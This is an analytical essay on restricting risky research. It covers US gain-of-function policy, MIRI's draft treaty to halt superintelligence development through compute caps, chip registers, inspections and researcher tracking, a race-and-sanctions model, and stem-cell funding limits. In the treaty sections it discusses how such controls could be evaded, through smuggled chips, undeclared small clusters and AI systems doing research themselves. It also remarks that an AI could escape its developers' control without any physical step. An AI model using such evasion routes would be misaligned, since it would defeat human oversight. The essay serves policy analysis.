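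In 2014 US government laboratories had a run of accidents with anthrax, smallpox and flu. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that none involved gain-of-function work, but they showed that even the best laboratories make mistakes. On 17 October the White House paused federal funding for projects that could be "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. (SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) An agency head could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

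The pause stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, later exempted 10 of them, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014) reported that seven of the 10, five MERS studies and two flu studies, could resume after two months.

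The MERS studies are the clearest example of projects that the pause caught by mistake. Ordinary mice don't get sick from MERS, so researchers were trying to develop a mouse version of the disease to test drugs and vaccines on. Adapting a virus to mice makes it more harmful in a mammal, so the work fell under the wording of the pause even though the mammal was a mouse. GBH's *NIH allows restart of MERS research that had been questioned* (2014) reported that Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert who worried about the flu experiments, thought it "reasonable and prudent" to let the coronavirus work resume.

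The other 11 projects stayed on hold until December 2017. By then Francis Collins, the NIH director, considered them probably obsolete, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. If Collins was right, a three-year pause permanently ended some of this research. The benefits may not have been lost, since a project can also become obsolete because somebody else has answered its question.

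The pause affected research outside the United States. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch ferret experiments, received stop-work orders because his funding was American. But the pause could not stop work that foreign governments or private donors paid for, and nobody seems to have counted how much research moved to other funders.

### The review system of 2017

The pause ended when the US health department set up a review board above the NIH. The board reviewed any proposal expected to create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning a human-altered microbe that is likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. To get funding, a project had to involve a credible source of a future pandemic, have no safer alternative that was equally good, and offer benefits that justified its risks, among other criteria.

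Over the next seven years the board reviewed four projects. It approved two that the pause had frozen, after changes to make them safer and more useful. A third received funding only for the parts that did not involve enhanced pathogens, and the board rejected the fourth in 2024.

Epstein reports that the low number surprised people who had helped write the policy. It is also hard to reconcile with a survey of biosafety staff at research institutions, in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant research never reached the board.

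Some research could avoid the board's review because of its purpose. Under the 2017 rules, microbes altered during surveillance or vaccine production did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they became. An advisory board had suggested only that such work would usually not need review. A virus made for a vaccine is no safer than any other if it escapes, and the government removed the exemption from its next policy, published in 2024.

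Officials also had a lot of discretion. The NIH decided that a grant for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell under neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 review, but told the laboratory to stop and report if its altered viruses grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH's infectious disease institute, shouted at each other in a hearing about whether this was gain-of-function research. Epstein thinks they were defining the term differently, with Paul meaning any work that made a virus more harmful and Fauci meaning work that required the board's review.

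### The 2025 order and the loss of grants

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which directed officials to replace the policy. The order also called for a suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". Under a new penalty, a violator can lose current federal funding immediately and be ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years. The government may also treat a scientist's violation as the employer's.

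Five years without federal money can end an academic biologist's career, and the threat to a university is even larger. If a university receives $500 million a year in federal life-science grants, a five-year ban would cost it $2.5 billion. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a ban is therefore an expected loss of $2.5 million, as much as a typical large grant of $500,000 a year provides over five years. The university's lawyers would have good reason to block even a project that is almost certainly legal.

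The order also makes violations easier to discover. Grant recipients must agree that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, a term from the False Claims Act. Under that law, the government can recover three times its losses from someone who lied to get paid. A whistleblower who brings the case can keep part of the money, so a technician who sees a forbidden experiment could make a lot of money by reporting it.

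The replacement policy was due in September 2025, but Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without one, which disappointed scientists who wanted strict limits. Meanwhile, the NIH looked for projects to suspend. Staff at its infectious disease institute drew up a list, then removed the projects they judged not to be dangerous. The NIH leadership called this inappropriate and ordered them to submit the full list, according to a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

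The suspensions covered a much wider range of research than in 2014. Treatment Action Group, a health campaign organisation, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them for research on tuberculosis. The order's definition includes making a microbe resistant to useful drugs, and scientists who study how tuberculosis becomes resistant may well do that. But the definition also requires that the research could have significant consequences for society, and tuberculosis spreads slowly and is usually curable with antibiotics. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in *Science*, reports that some of the other suspended projects did not use pathogens and studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses. In September 2026, more than a year later, 40 projects were still on hold.

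The new policy came out in July 2026, more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research has a "substantial risk" of producing one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to vaccines, and could seriously harm society. Research that "could potentially" produce one of these outcomes needs a recommendation from a new independent board, which should decide within 90 days. Agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance, and the suspensions continue at least until the guidance and the board are in place.

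Scientists must now state in writing whether their proposals fall into either category, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Nagin found that certainty deters better than severity, so those audits may deter more than the five-year ban. The policy can also punish a scientist who fails to recognise that an experiment has unexpectedly become dangerous. This removes the temptation not to look for danger, but an honest researcher could lose five years of funding for a mistake.

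Whether a project is banned or merely reviewed depends on whether a result is a "substantial risk" or only "could potentially" happen, and scientists have to judge this before they do the experiment. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, objected that researchers can't always predict a result, which is why they do experiments. Epstein had answered an earlier version of this complaint by saying that any rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to rely on a forecast. Both points are correct, which suggests that such a rule will always stop some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones.

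### What virologists lost and what the public gained

Virologists say the restrictions have kept them from learning things that would help in a pandemic. If scientists know which mutations let bird flu spread between mammals, for example, health officials can watch for those mutations in birds and start on a vaccine sooner. The laboratory behind the Wisconsin ferret experiments later engineered flu viruses that could streamline vaccine manufacture, and the researchers argued that this work showed the risk of curbing gain-of-function studies, according to UW–Madison's *Flu study highlights risks of banning ‘dangerous’ research, investigators say*. The American Society for Microbiology wrote that the 2025 suspensions were hampering the development of treatments and diagnostics.

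Nobody has measured these losses, but they could be large for tuberculosis, which kills about 1.2 million people a year. If the suspended projects would eventually have cut deaths by even 1 percent, each year of delay would mean about 12,000 more deaths. Most basic research achieves far less than that, so the true figure is probably much lower.

Supporters of the restrictions doubt that the riskiest experiments help much. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, said in 2017 that they had "done almost nothing to improve our preparedness for pandemic". The main benefit of stopping them is a lower chance of an accident that would kill millions. In 2014 Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working on transmissible, virulent flu causes an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths a year. By their lowest estimate, closing one such laboratory for three years would save 6,000 lives.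 Fouchier replied that, with his laboratory's precautions, such an accident should happen less than once in 33 billion years. Experts disagree so widely about this risk that the measured costs and benefits can't show whether the pause was worthwhile.

The pause produced a formal review process, which Lipsitch called "a small step forward". He has long wanted stricter controls, but said that the latest version, the 2026 policy, could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gronvall thinks the policy was meant to scare scientists away from infectious disease research altogether. The microbiologists' society would rather spend money on safer laboratories and better training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

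### What carries over to AI

A law to slow AI research would face almost all of the same trouble with definitions. Over more than a decade of trying to define dangerous virus research, the government has gone from a rule that led to four reviews in seven years to one that stopped work on antibodies. AI is harder to define, since biologists at least agree on what a virus is. An AI law would probably also catch harmless projects at first, and the MERS studies show the value of a quick way to release them.

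Grant ineligibility would work poorly as a penalty in AI research. It works in biology because so many laboratories depend on federal money. Even there it doesn't reach privately funded work, and according to the 2026 policy, stopping that work would require new legislation. A company that pays for its AI research out of revenue and investment loses nothing if the government bars it from grants. The penalty would fall mainly on universities, which can't afford to train the largest models anyway, and some of their researchers might join the companies. A ban on government contracts would hurt companies more, but only those that sell a lot to the government.

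AI research also needs no animals, high-containment laboratories or patients. He Jiankui needed eight couples, a fertility clinic and several colleagues, any of whom could have revealed his work. A programmer can modify a published model alone, though a large training run involves many people who could reveal it.

The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless a country or organisation on a US list of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that a White House group will instead monitor how AI is used in biology. Allowing computational research is sensible for viruses, because a design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it in a laboratory, where the government can intervene. An AI system, however, would not need a physical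 step like this to escape its developers' control.

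## A draft treaty that would restrict AI research itself

A ban in one country leaves researchers in other countries free to continue, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries in halting progress toward artificial superintelligence (ASI), possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that regards human extinction as the likely result of building ASI with today's methods. They say that the political will to adopt the treaty does not exist yet.

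The draft defines ASI as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can't test a model for that ability, so the treaty would limit things they can count or watch, starting with training runs and chips. It presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build ASI.

### Limits on training and chips

The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders bill. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 operations. For a new model between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would have to report its code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller training runs would need no permission.

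These limits would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the threshold below the size of existing models to leave a margin for better training methods. The coalition could exempt larger runs for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests.

Enforcing the limits requires knowing where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters and would then update it every 90 days. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a group with a few undeclared chips could train a small model but would struggle to train a forbidden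 one.

New chips are fairly easy to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. Chips already sold are harder to track, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Anyone who connected 100,000 of them could reach the forbidden level in under three hours, though the electricity use of a site that size makes it hard to hide. A hundred chips would need about four months but would be much harder to find.

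### How countries would check one another

At declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure electricity use and limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow enough connections can answer customers' questions but can't train a large model. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

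To find undeclared sites, countries would rely mostly on their own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, who would get asylum. They could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, up to 20 times a year in any one country, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the treaty's governing council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this part of the draft, has the better rule that an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council votes to stop it. A veto would at least look suspicious, and the other country could still act on its own intelligence.

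A country that cheats would first face sanctions, and could eventually face sabotage or military strikes on data centres. Countries outside the treaty would face the same threat. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues call force a last resort and think spelling out the threat makes it a better deterrent. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but that promise is hard to believe between two nuclear powers, and a country that never joined would not have made it.

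### How a limit on computing power wears out

Even a perfectly enforced limit on computing power would lose its effect over time because of algorithmic progress. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If a dangerous model needs M times the permitted amount today, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then

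years until the limit stops working = log M ÷ log r

For a model that needs 100 times the permitted amount, that is about 4.2 years at the 3-fold rate and 1.1 years at the 60-fold rate.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Dangerous model needs 10 times the limit | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

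Which column is right depends on how much computing a dangerous model would take, which nobody knows. A government could tighten the limit, but at the 60-fold rate, making it ten times stricter would add only seven months.

It would also have to monitor ever smaller clusters. At the 3-fold rate, the 16-chip threshold would need to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, and at the 60-fold rate in about eight months. After that, it would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong to try. Chips are also getting about 1.3-fold cheaper each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so even at the 3-fold rate the cost of reaching a given capability falls almost fourfold a year.

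The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 3-fold figure comes from a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and colleagues, which looked at models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only the first and largest stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025, includes later stages of training, and gives a range of 16-fold to 60-fold. The 60-fold figure may be too high, because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests used in such comparisons.

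Other estimates mostly fall closer to the bottom of the range. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about 10-fold, but its individual estimates run from 2-fold to 400-fold and it describes the method as quite unreliable. If the true rate is between 3-fold and 10-fold a year, a limit with a hundredfold margin would last two to four years, far short of the decades that MIRI thinks a halt might need.

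Some evidence suggests that a limit would last longer than this, because it would also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains to two innovations that improve efficiency more as models get bigger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If models stopped growing, this kind of gain would mostly stop too. A University of Chicago team found, in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, that the largest past advances took a lot of computing power to develop and validate.

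This weakens the case for banning research, since a limit on training would already achieve part of what the ban is meant to do. But MIRI also worries about sudden jumps in efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. A jump of that size would use up more than two fifths of a hundredfold margin, measured on a logarithmic scale, with little warning.

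### What the research ban would cover

The draft would therefore restrict four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI;
- ways to spread training over many small sites;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A technical body would sort this research into projects that may continue under supervision and projects that must stop. The treaty would also forbid funding, teaching or publishing research in the second group. Research on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

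That line is hard to draw in advance. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages, which sounds like a particular use. The technical body could correct such mistakes quickly, because its director could redraw the line immediately for up to 30 days when waiting would be dangerous. But this power could also make a scientist's lawful project illegal overnight.

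The ban would also need to cover work on training data as well as algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the measured progress may come from better data. The draft counts data preparation among the methods used to create frontier models, but much of that work is hiring experts to write good answers to questions, which looks like ordinary publishing.

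### Keeping track of researchers

Each country would set up an agency to tell researchers what the treaty forbids and to punish those who do it anyway. National law would set the size of the penalties. To check that other countries were enforcing the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that might be doing forbidden work. The treaty's formal register lists chips, but officials would need a list of names to track thousands of careers, so in practice they would keep a register of researchers too.

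Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because frontier AI research depends on so few people. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier AI. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If each researcher had four interviews a year and each interviewer could do 200 a year, covering the 5,000 would take 100 interviewers and covering all 70,000 would take 1,400. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency employs about 2,500 people.

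Researchers can lie in interviews, but large projects are still hard to keep secret because so many people know about them. If each participant has a 2 percent chance of reporting a project, a team of 100 has an 87 percent chance of being exposed, while a team of five has about a 10 percent chance. So the treaty would be much better at stopping the kind of research that today's companies do than at stopping a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers.

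Governments could also pay researchers to do something else. In 1994 the United States and other countries set up a centre that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research likewise proposes steering key AI researchers toward safer activities. Paying 5,000 people $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion annually, a small fraction of what AI companies spend on data centres.

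### How the research ban could fail

Barnett, who also helped write the draft treaty, points out that interviews and tracking would work less well if researchers moved to countries that refuse to cooperate. Such moves also weaken national bans, although a treaty that nearly every country joined would leave researchers fewer places to go.

He also warns that some governments may refuse inspectors access to their classified research programmes. This would cause trouble even if no country had a secret AI project, because each would still need to convince its rivals that it had none. The small number of top researchers makes a secret project easier to detect, since other governments would probably notice if several dozen of them stopped publishing and disappeared from their jobs.

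The hardest problem is AI that does the research itself. Interviews and job records are useless against it, and a company could replace the researchers it lost with copies of a model. Research might also speed up as the models improved. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models AI progress as taking about 15 months to cover the first half of a capability scale and only about three months to cover the second.

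A treaty would then have to control inference as well as training, which is much harder because a model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few. Deleting the model would not solve this either, because developers make many copies during training and nobody has a reliable way to prove to another country that all of them are gone. Barnett therefore thinks governments should prepare to restrict AI before such models exist.

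### When sanctions help and when they do harm

The draft treaty rests on the assumption that stopping fast, risky developers does more good than harm. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) used a mathematical model of a technology race to work out when that is true.

In their model, two teams compete for a large prize. In each round a team can work safely, which costs money, or skip the precautions and work s times as fast. A team that wins by working unsafely has a probability p of a disaster in which it loses everything. Teams tend to copy whichever approach has earned the most.

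Take s = 1.5, and let 1 be what each of two safe teams can expect to win per unit of time. If the prize is so large that smaller costs and profits don't matter, the expected winnings are:

| Risk of disaster | Each of two safe teams | Each of two unsafe teams | One unsafe team against a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

At a 60 percent risk, both teams would be better off working safely. But a team that cuts corners against a safe rival wins 1.2 instead of 1, and the safe rival gets almost nothing, so unsafe work spreads. At 90 percent, unsafe work is so dangerous that teams avoid it without outside pressure. At 10 percent, the extra speed is worth the risk even when both teams take it.

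Two unsafe teams each expect s(1 − p), which is less than 1 when p > 1 − 1/s. Safe work spreads by itself when p > 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, the boundaries between these cases are 33 and 78 percent, and sanctions are needed only when p is between these values.

In the model, the teams themselves impose sanctions. A safe team can slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, but loses some speed of its own. Han and colleagues found that in the middle range, this generally reduces unsafe work, even if the safe team loses as much speed as its target. It works best when the sanction slows the safe team only a little and the target a lot.

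Below the 33 percent boundary, the same sanctions, which hurt an unsafe team badly and its safe rival little, do harm because they suppress innovation that was worth its risk. Government penalties probably fit this description, since a prison sentence for an unsafe developer doesn't hurt its safe rival. At a 10 percent risk, pushing both teams into safe work would cut their expected winnings from 1.35 to 1, or by about a quarter. Rewards that speed up safe teams don't cause this harm in the model, though in the middle range they usually work less well than sanctions. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody yet knows how large the risk is and sanctions when it is clearly high.

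The model's 33 percent threshold assumes that a disaster hurts only the team that caused it. If everyone else also loses 100 times what a safe team expects to win, safe work is better for society whenever the risk exceeds about 0.5 percent. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies a halt, so the higher threshold seems to count against MIRI's treaty, but the lower one does not. The model also leaves out what the public gains from faster innovation, which would raise the threshold. That gain might be decisive for an ordinary product, but it is hard to see how it could be for a technology with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone.

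Rules can also fail by putting the duty on the wrong company. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models companies that build general-purpose AI and others that adapt it for particular uses. In this model, badly designed minimum standards can lower overall safety, because the builders do less safety work and rely on what the law requires of the adapters. MIRI's draft mostly avoids this problem by restricting the builders directly.

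### Surveillance and free speech

The treaty would have governments question scientists, follow their careers and monitor what private companies run on their computers. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers. But they argue that the current path is far more likely to end in authoritarian rule, because a group of perhaps ten people or fewer could gain unrivalled power by building an ASI that obeyed them. They suggest limiting abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

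The reply is reasonable if ASI is close and its builders can control it. But the treaty's two most powerful members would be governments that already run large surveillance programmes, and the suggested safeguards are described only briefly. MIRI's own earlier ratings are also less one-sided. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of locking in a bad regime as medium under a global halt, the same as under today's light regulation, and as high only under a US government race to build ASI.

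The ban on teaching and publishing would also run into the First Amendment, which a treaty can't override. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law is constitutional. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and defend the treaty's restrictions only as necessary to prevent ASI.

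### Whether countries would agree, and what they could keep

Scher and colleagues expect political will to appear once leaders understand the danger. They suggest starting with joint declarations, hotlines and shared information about data centres, and adding limits later. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite deep distrust. But those inspectors counted missiles, which is easier than confirming that nobody is working on an idea. Leaders may also study the danger carefully and still disagree with MIRI about how great it is, as many experts do.

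Some people who want a pause prefer a short one, during which AI systems could help work out how to make more capable AI safe. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem, or may not be trustworthy enough to work on it. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but want a treaty that can last longer in case five years isn't enough.

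On lost benefits, Scher and colleagues mainly argue that people could keep using the AI they already have. Data centres would go on running existing models, and chip factories would go on making chips for them. A halt would therefore sacrifice much less than switching AI off, although they acknowledge that the world would give up the benefits of better general-purpose models.

The offer depends on existing models being unable to do much AI research. Scher and colleagues thought this was true in August 2025, but it is doubtful now, because METR estimates that AI-assisted research explains most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. By the draft's logic, a treaty signed today might have to restrict how people use the most capable models already on sale, and if inspectors couldn't tell research from ordinary work, the chips running those models would have to be switched off.

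## The 2001 US limits on stem-cell funding

In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted research on human embryonic stem cells by limiting what federal money could pay for, without the inspectors, registers or threat of force that a treaty like MIRI's would need. These cells can turn into nearly any type of cell, and scientists get them by destroying embryos about a week old. Bush objected to that destruction and did not consider the research dangerous. Even so, his policy is the best-measured case of a government declining to fund research that stays legal. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated that American research fell 35 to 40 percent behind its expected level, mostly in the first three years. Later studies disagree about whether it fell behind at all.

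### What the policy allowed

James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. One embryo can yield a "line", a population of cells that keeps dividing and that laboratories can share. Bush announced his policy at 9 p.m. on 9 August 2001, and federal money could pay for research on a line only if somebody had begun extracting the cells before then. The NIH's *Notice of Criteria for Federal Funding of Research* (2001) also required that the embryo be left over from fertility treatment and that the donors had given informed consent without payment. Federal money could not pay for making new lines or for creating or cloning embryos.

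Stem-cell research that was ineligible for federal funding remained legal under federal law for anyone with private, state or local money. Geron, a California biotechnology company, had paid for Thomson's original discovery and continued to fund his work. But scientists who also had federal grants had to keep this research physically and organisationally separate from their federally funded work.

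The White House promised in its *Fact Sheet* (2001) that more than 60 existing lines would be eligible. The NIH later listed 78, but only 22 were available, according to Johnson and Williams in *Stem Cell Research*. Most of the old lines had been grown on mouse cells and were contaminated, so they were of little use for treating people. *Differential Impact of Science Policy* (Moon and Cho, 2014) cites a finding that researchers actively used only four.

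Bush's 2001 policy was a cut only relative to the funding that scientists had expected. Since the mid-1990s Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. The Clinton administration decided that it could still fund research on embryonic stem-cell lines that others had made, and invited applications in 2000, but Bush put them on hold before the NIH had made any grants. His policy therefore led to the first federal grants for embryonic stem-cell research, as The Washington Times (2009) pointed out. These grants came to about $24 million in 2005, out of $550 million for stem-cell research of all kinds.

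*Executive Order 13505* (Obama, 2009) revoked the policy on 9 March 2009. Congress's rule is still in force, so federal grants can pay for research on newer lines but not for making them. The list of approved lines has grown to 503 (NIH, 2026). NIH stopped reviewing new lines in January 2026 while it considers whether other methods could replace them.

### The drop and the recovery

To measure the policy's effect, Furman and colleagues had to estimate what American scientists would have done without it. They started with 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from an NIH report of June 2001, and counted the later papers that cited them, since anyone who built on the discovery would probably cite at least one. For comparison, they did the same for 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Americans had pioneered both fields in 1998, and scientists thought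 them about equally important, but no government had restricted research on RNA interference.

They then compared American papers with foreign ones in both fields. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Americans and foreigners each publish 100 papers a year in each field before the policy. Afterwards, for every 100 foreign papers, Americans publish 90 on RNA interference and 54 on stem cells. One would expect the drop to 90 even without the policy, as science spreads to other countries. American stem-cell research is therefore at 54/90, or 60 percent, of its expected level, a shortfall of 40 percent.

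The shortfall was 51 percent in 2001, 59 percent in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent from 2004 to 2007. It was largest in 2003, and by 2007 Furman and colleagues could no longer detect it.

The recovery came mostly from rich universities and from scientists with foreign partners. At the top 25 American research universities, the average shortfall was about 33 percent and almost disappeared after 2003. At other institutions in the country, it was 46 percent and never fully disappeared. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign co-authors fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards, while papers by Americans alone did much worse. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, which few universities could do.

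The drop in 2001 seems too early for the August announcement to have caused it. Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so most papers published in 2001 came from work that began before the announcement. They attribute the drop to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, which may be part of the explanation. Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem-cell scientist in San Francisco, announced in July 2001 that he was moving to Cambridge in England. But no laboratory had lost a federal grant for this work, because there hadn't been any, and uncertainty alone seems unlikely to have halved the field's output within months.

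### Why other studies found no loss

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, also found no relative decline. The studies counted different things:

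| Study | Papers counted | Compared with | Result for the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman and colleagues | Papers citing 16 early stem-cell papers, to 2007 | Papers citing early work on RNA interference | 35–40% below expected level, mostly in 2001–2003 |
| Vakili and colleagues | 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem-cell research, and RNA interference | 34% of papers, against 29% and 34% in the comparison fields |
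| Löser and colleagues | Papers reporting experiments with the cells, 2002–2011 | Earlier US share | About 41% of papers in both halves of the period |
| Moon and Cho | 993 papers in three subfields, 1998–2008 | US share of the field as a whole | Drop only in making new lines, then a recovery |

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers from the five years after Thomson's discovery, about 2 percent of their total. If Americans wrote 14 of those and would have written 28 without the limits, their share for the whole period would change by less than one percentage point. A loss that was deepest when so few papers were appearing would therefore hardly show in a count that runs to 2010. Vakili and colleagues do mention an "early dampening".

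The studies also differ in what they count as research. The 16 early papers received about 32 citations each per year, or roughly 500 in total. Löser and colleagues counted only about 90 papers a year from 2002 to 2006 that reported experiments with human embryonic stem cells. Even allowing for papers that cite several of the 16, many of the citations must have come from reviews, animal studies and other work that didn't use these cells. The stricter count has no trough in 2003, when Americans wrote 14 of the world's 31 papers, or 45 percent.

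Löser and colleagues also object to RNA interference as a comparison. Any competent molecular biology laboratory could take it up, whereas embryonic stem cells are scarce, hard to keep alive, and require special training to grow. The objection is fair, but it's not obvious which way this difference biases the result, since an easy technique also spreads quickly abroad.

In a more telling check, Furman and colleagues used other stem-cell research as the comparison and found a US shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because scientists could easily switch from human embryonic cells to mouse or adult cells. But if Americans had switched, US output in the comparison field would have risen and made the shortfall look larger. The shortfall was smaller than in the main estimate, so either that estimate is too high or the policy also held back other stem-cell research.

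The American share of papers on embryonic stem cells held steady, but it might have been higher without the limits. In 2007 scientists learned to turn ordinary human cells into induced pluripotent stem cells, which behave much like embryonic ones but don't require an embryo. American laboratories published 67 percent of the papers on these cells in 2008 and 49 percent in 2011, compared with 41 percent of those on embryonic cells.

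The evidence suggests a real but brief loss, probably smaller than 35 to 40 percent for experiments with the cells themselves, and no detectable loss in total output by the end of the decade. Applying the larger estimate to the stricter count still gives a modest loss. Americans published 185 experimental papers from 2002 to 2006. If the limits reduced that number by 37.5 percent, the midpoint of the estimate, Americans would otherwise have published 296, or about 111 more. That is about eight months of work at the 2011 rate of 174 papers a year.

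The loss was clearest in the research the policy targeted most directly. Moon and Cho found that the American share of papers on making new stem-cell lines fell from 25 percent in 1998–2001 to 14 percent in 2002–2005, then recovered to 27 percent in 2006–2008. Over the same years the American share of papers on turning stem cells into other cell types rose from 25 to 33 percent. But the 25 percent for new lines represents only two American papers and the 14 percent only five, so one or two more papers would have changed the comparison.

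### Where the work and the money went

In November 2004, California's voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research over about ten years and set up an institute to distribute it. That is about $300 million a year, more than 12 times what the NIH spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2005. New York began offering $600 million in 2007, according to ITPro's *Obama lifts stem cell funding ban*. Vakili and colleagues put total state funding at $250 million in 2007, nearly three times the $88 million that the NIH spent in 2008.

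This money came at least partly because of the federal limits. California probably wouldn't have borrowed $3 billion for research that the federal government was already funding generously. So the policy may have increased total funding for the research it restricted.

But the state money was slow to arrive. New Jersey made the first state grants for research projects in December 2005, and lawsuits held up California's bonds until 2007. American output had begun to recover in 2004, so private donors and foreign partners must have accounted for most of the early recovery. Furman and colleagues estimate, from public pledges and company spending, that private funding roughly matched public funding in the years after the policy.

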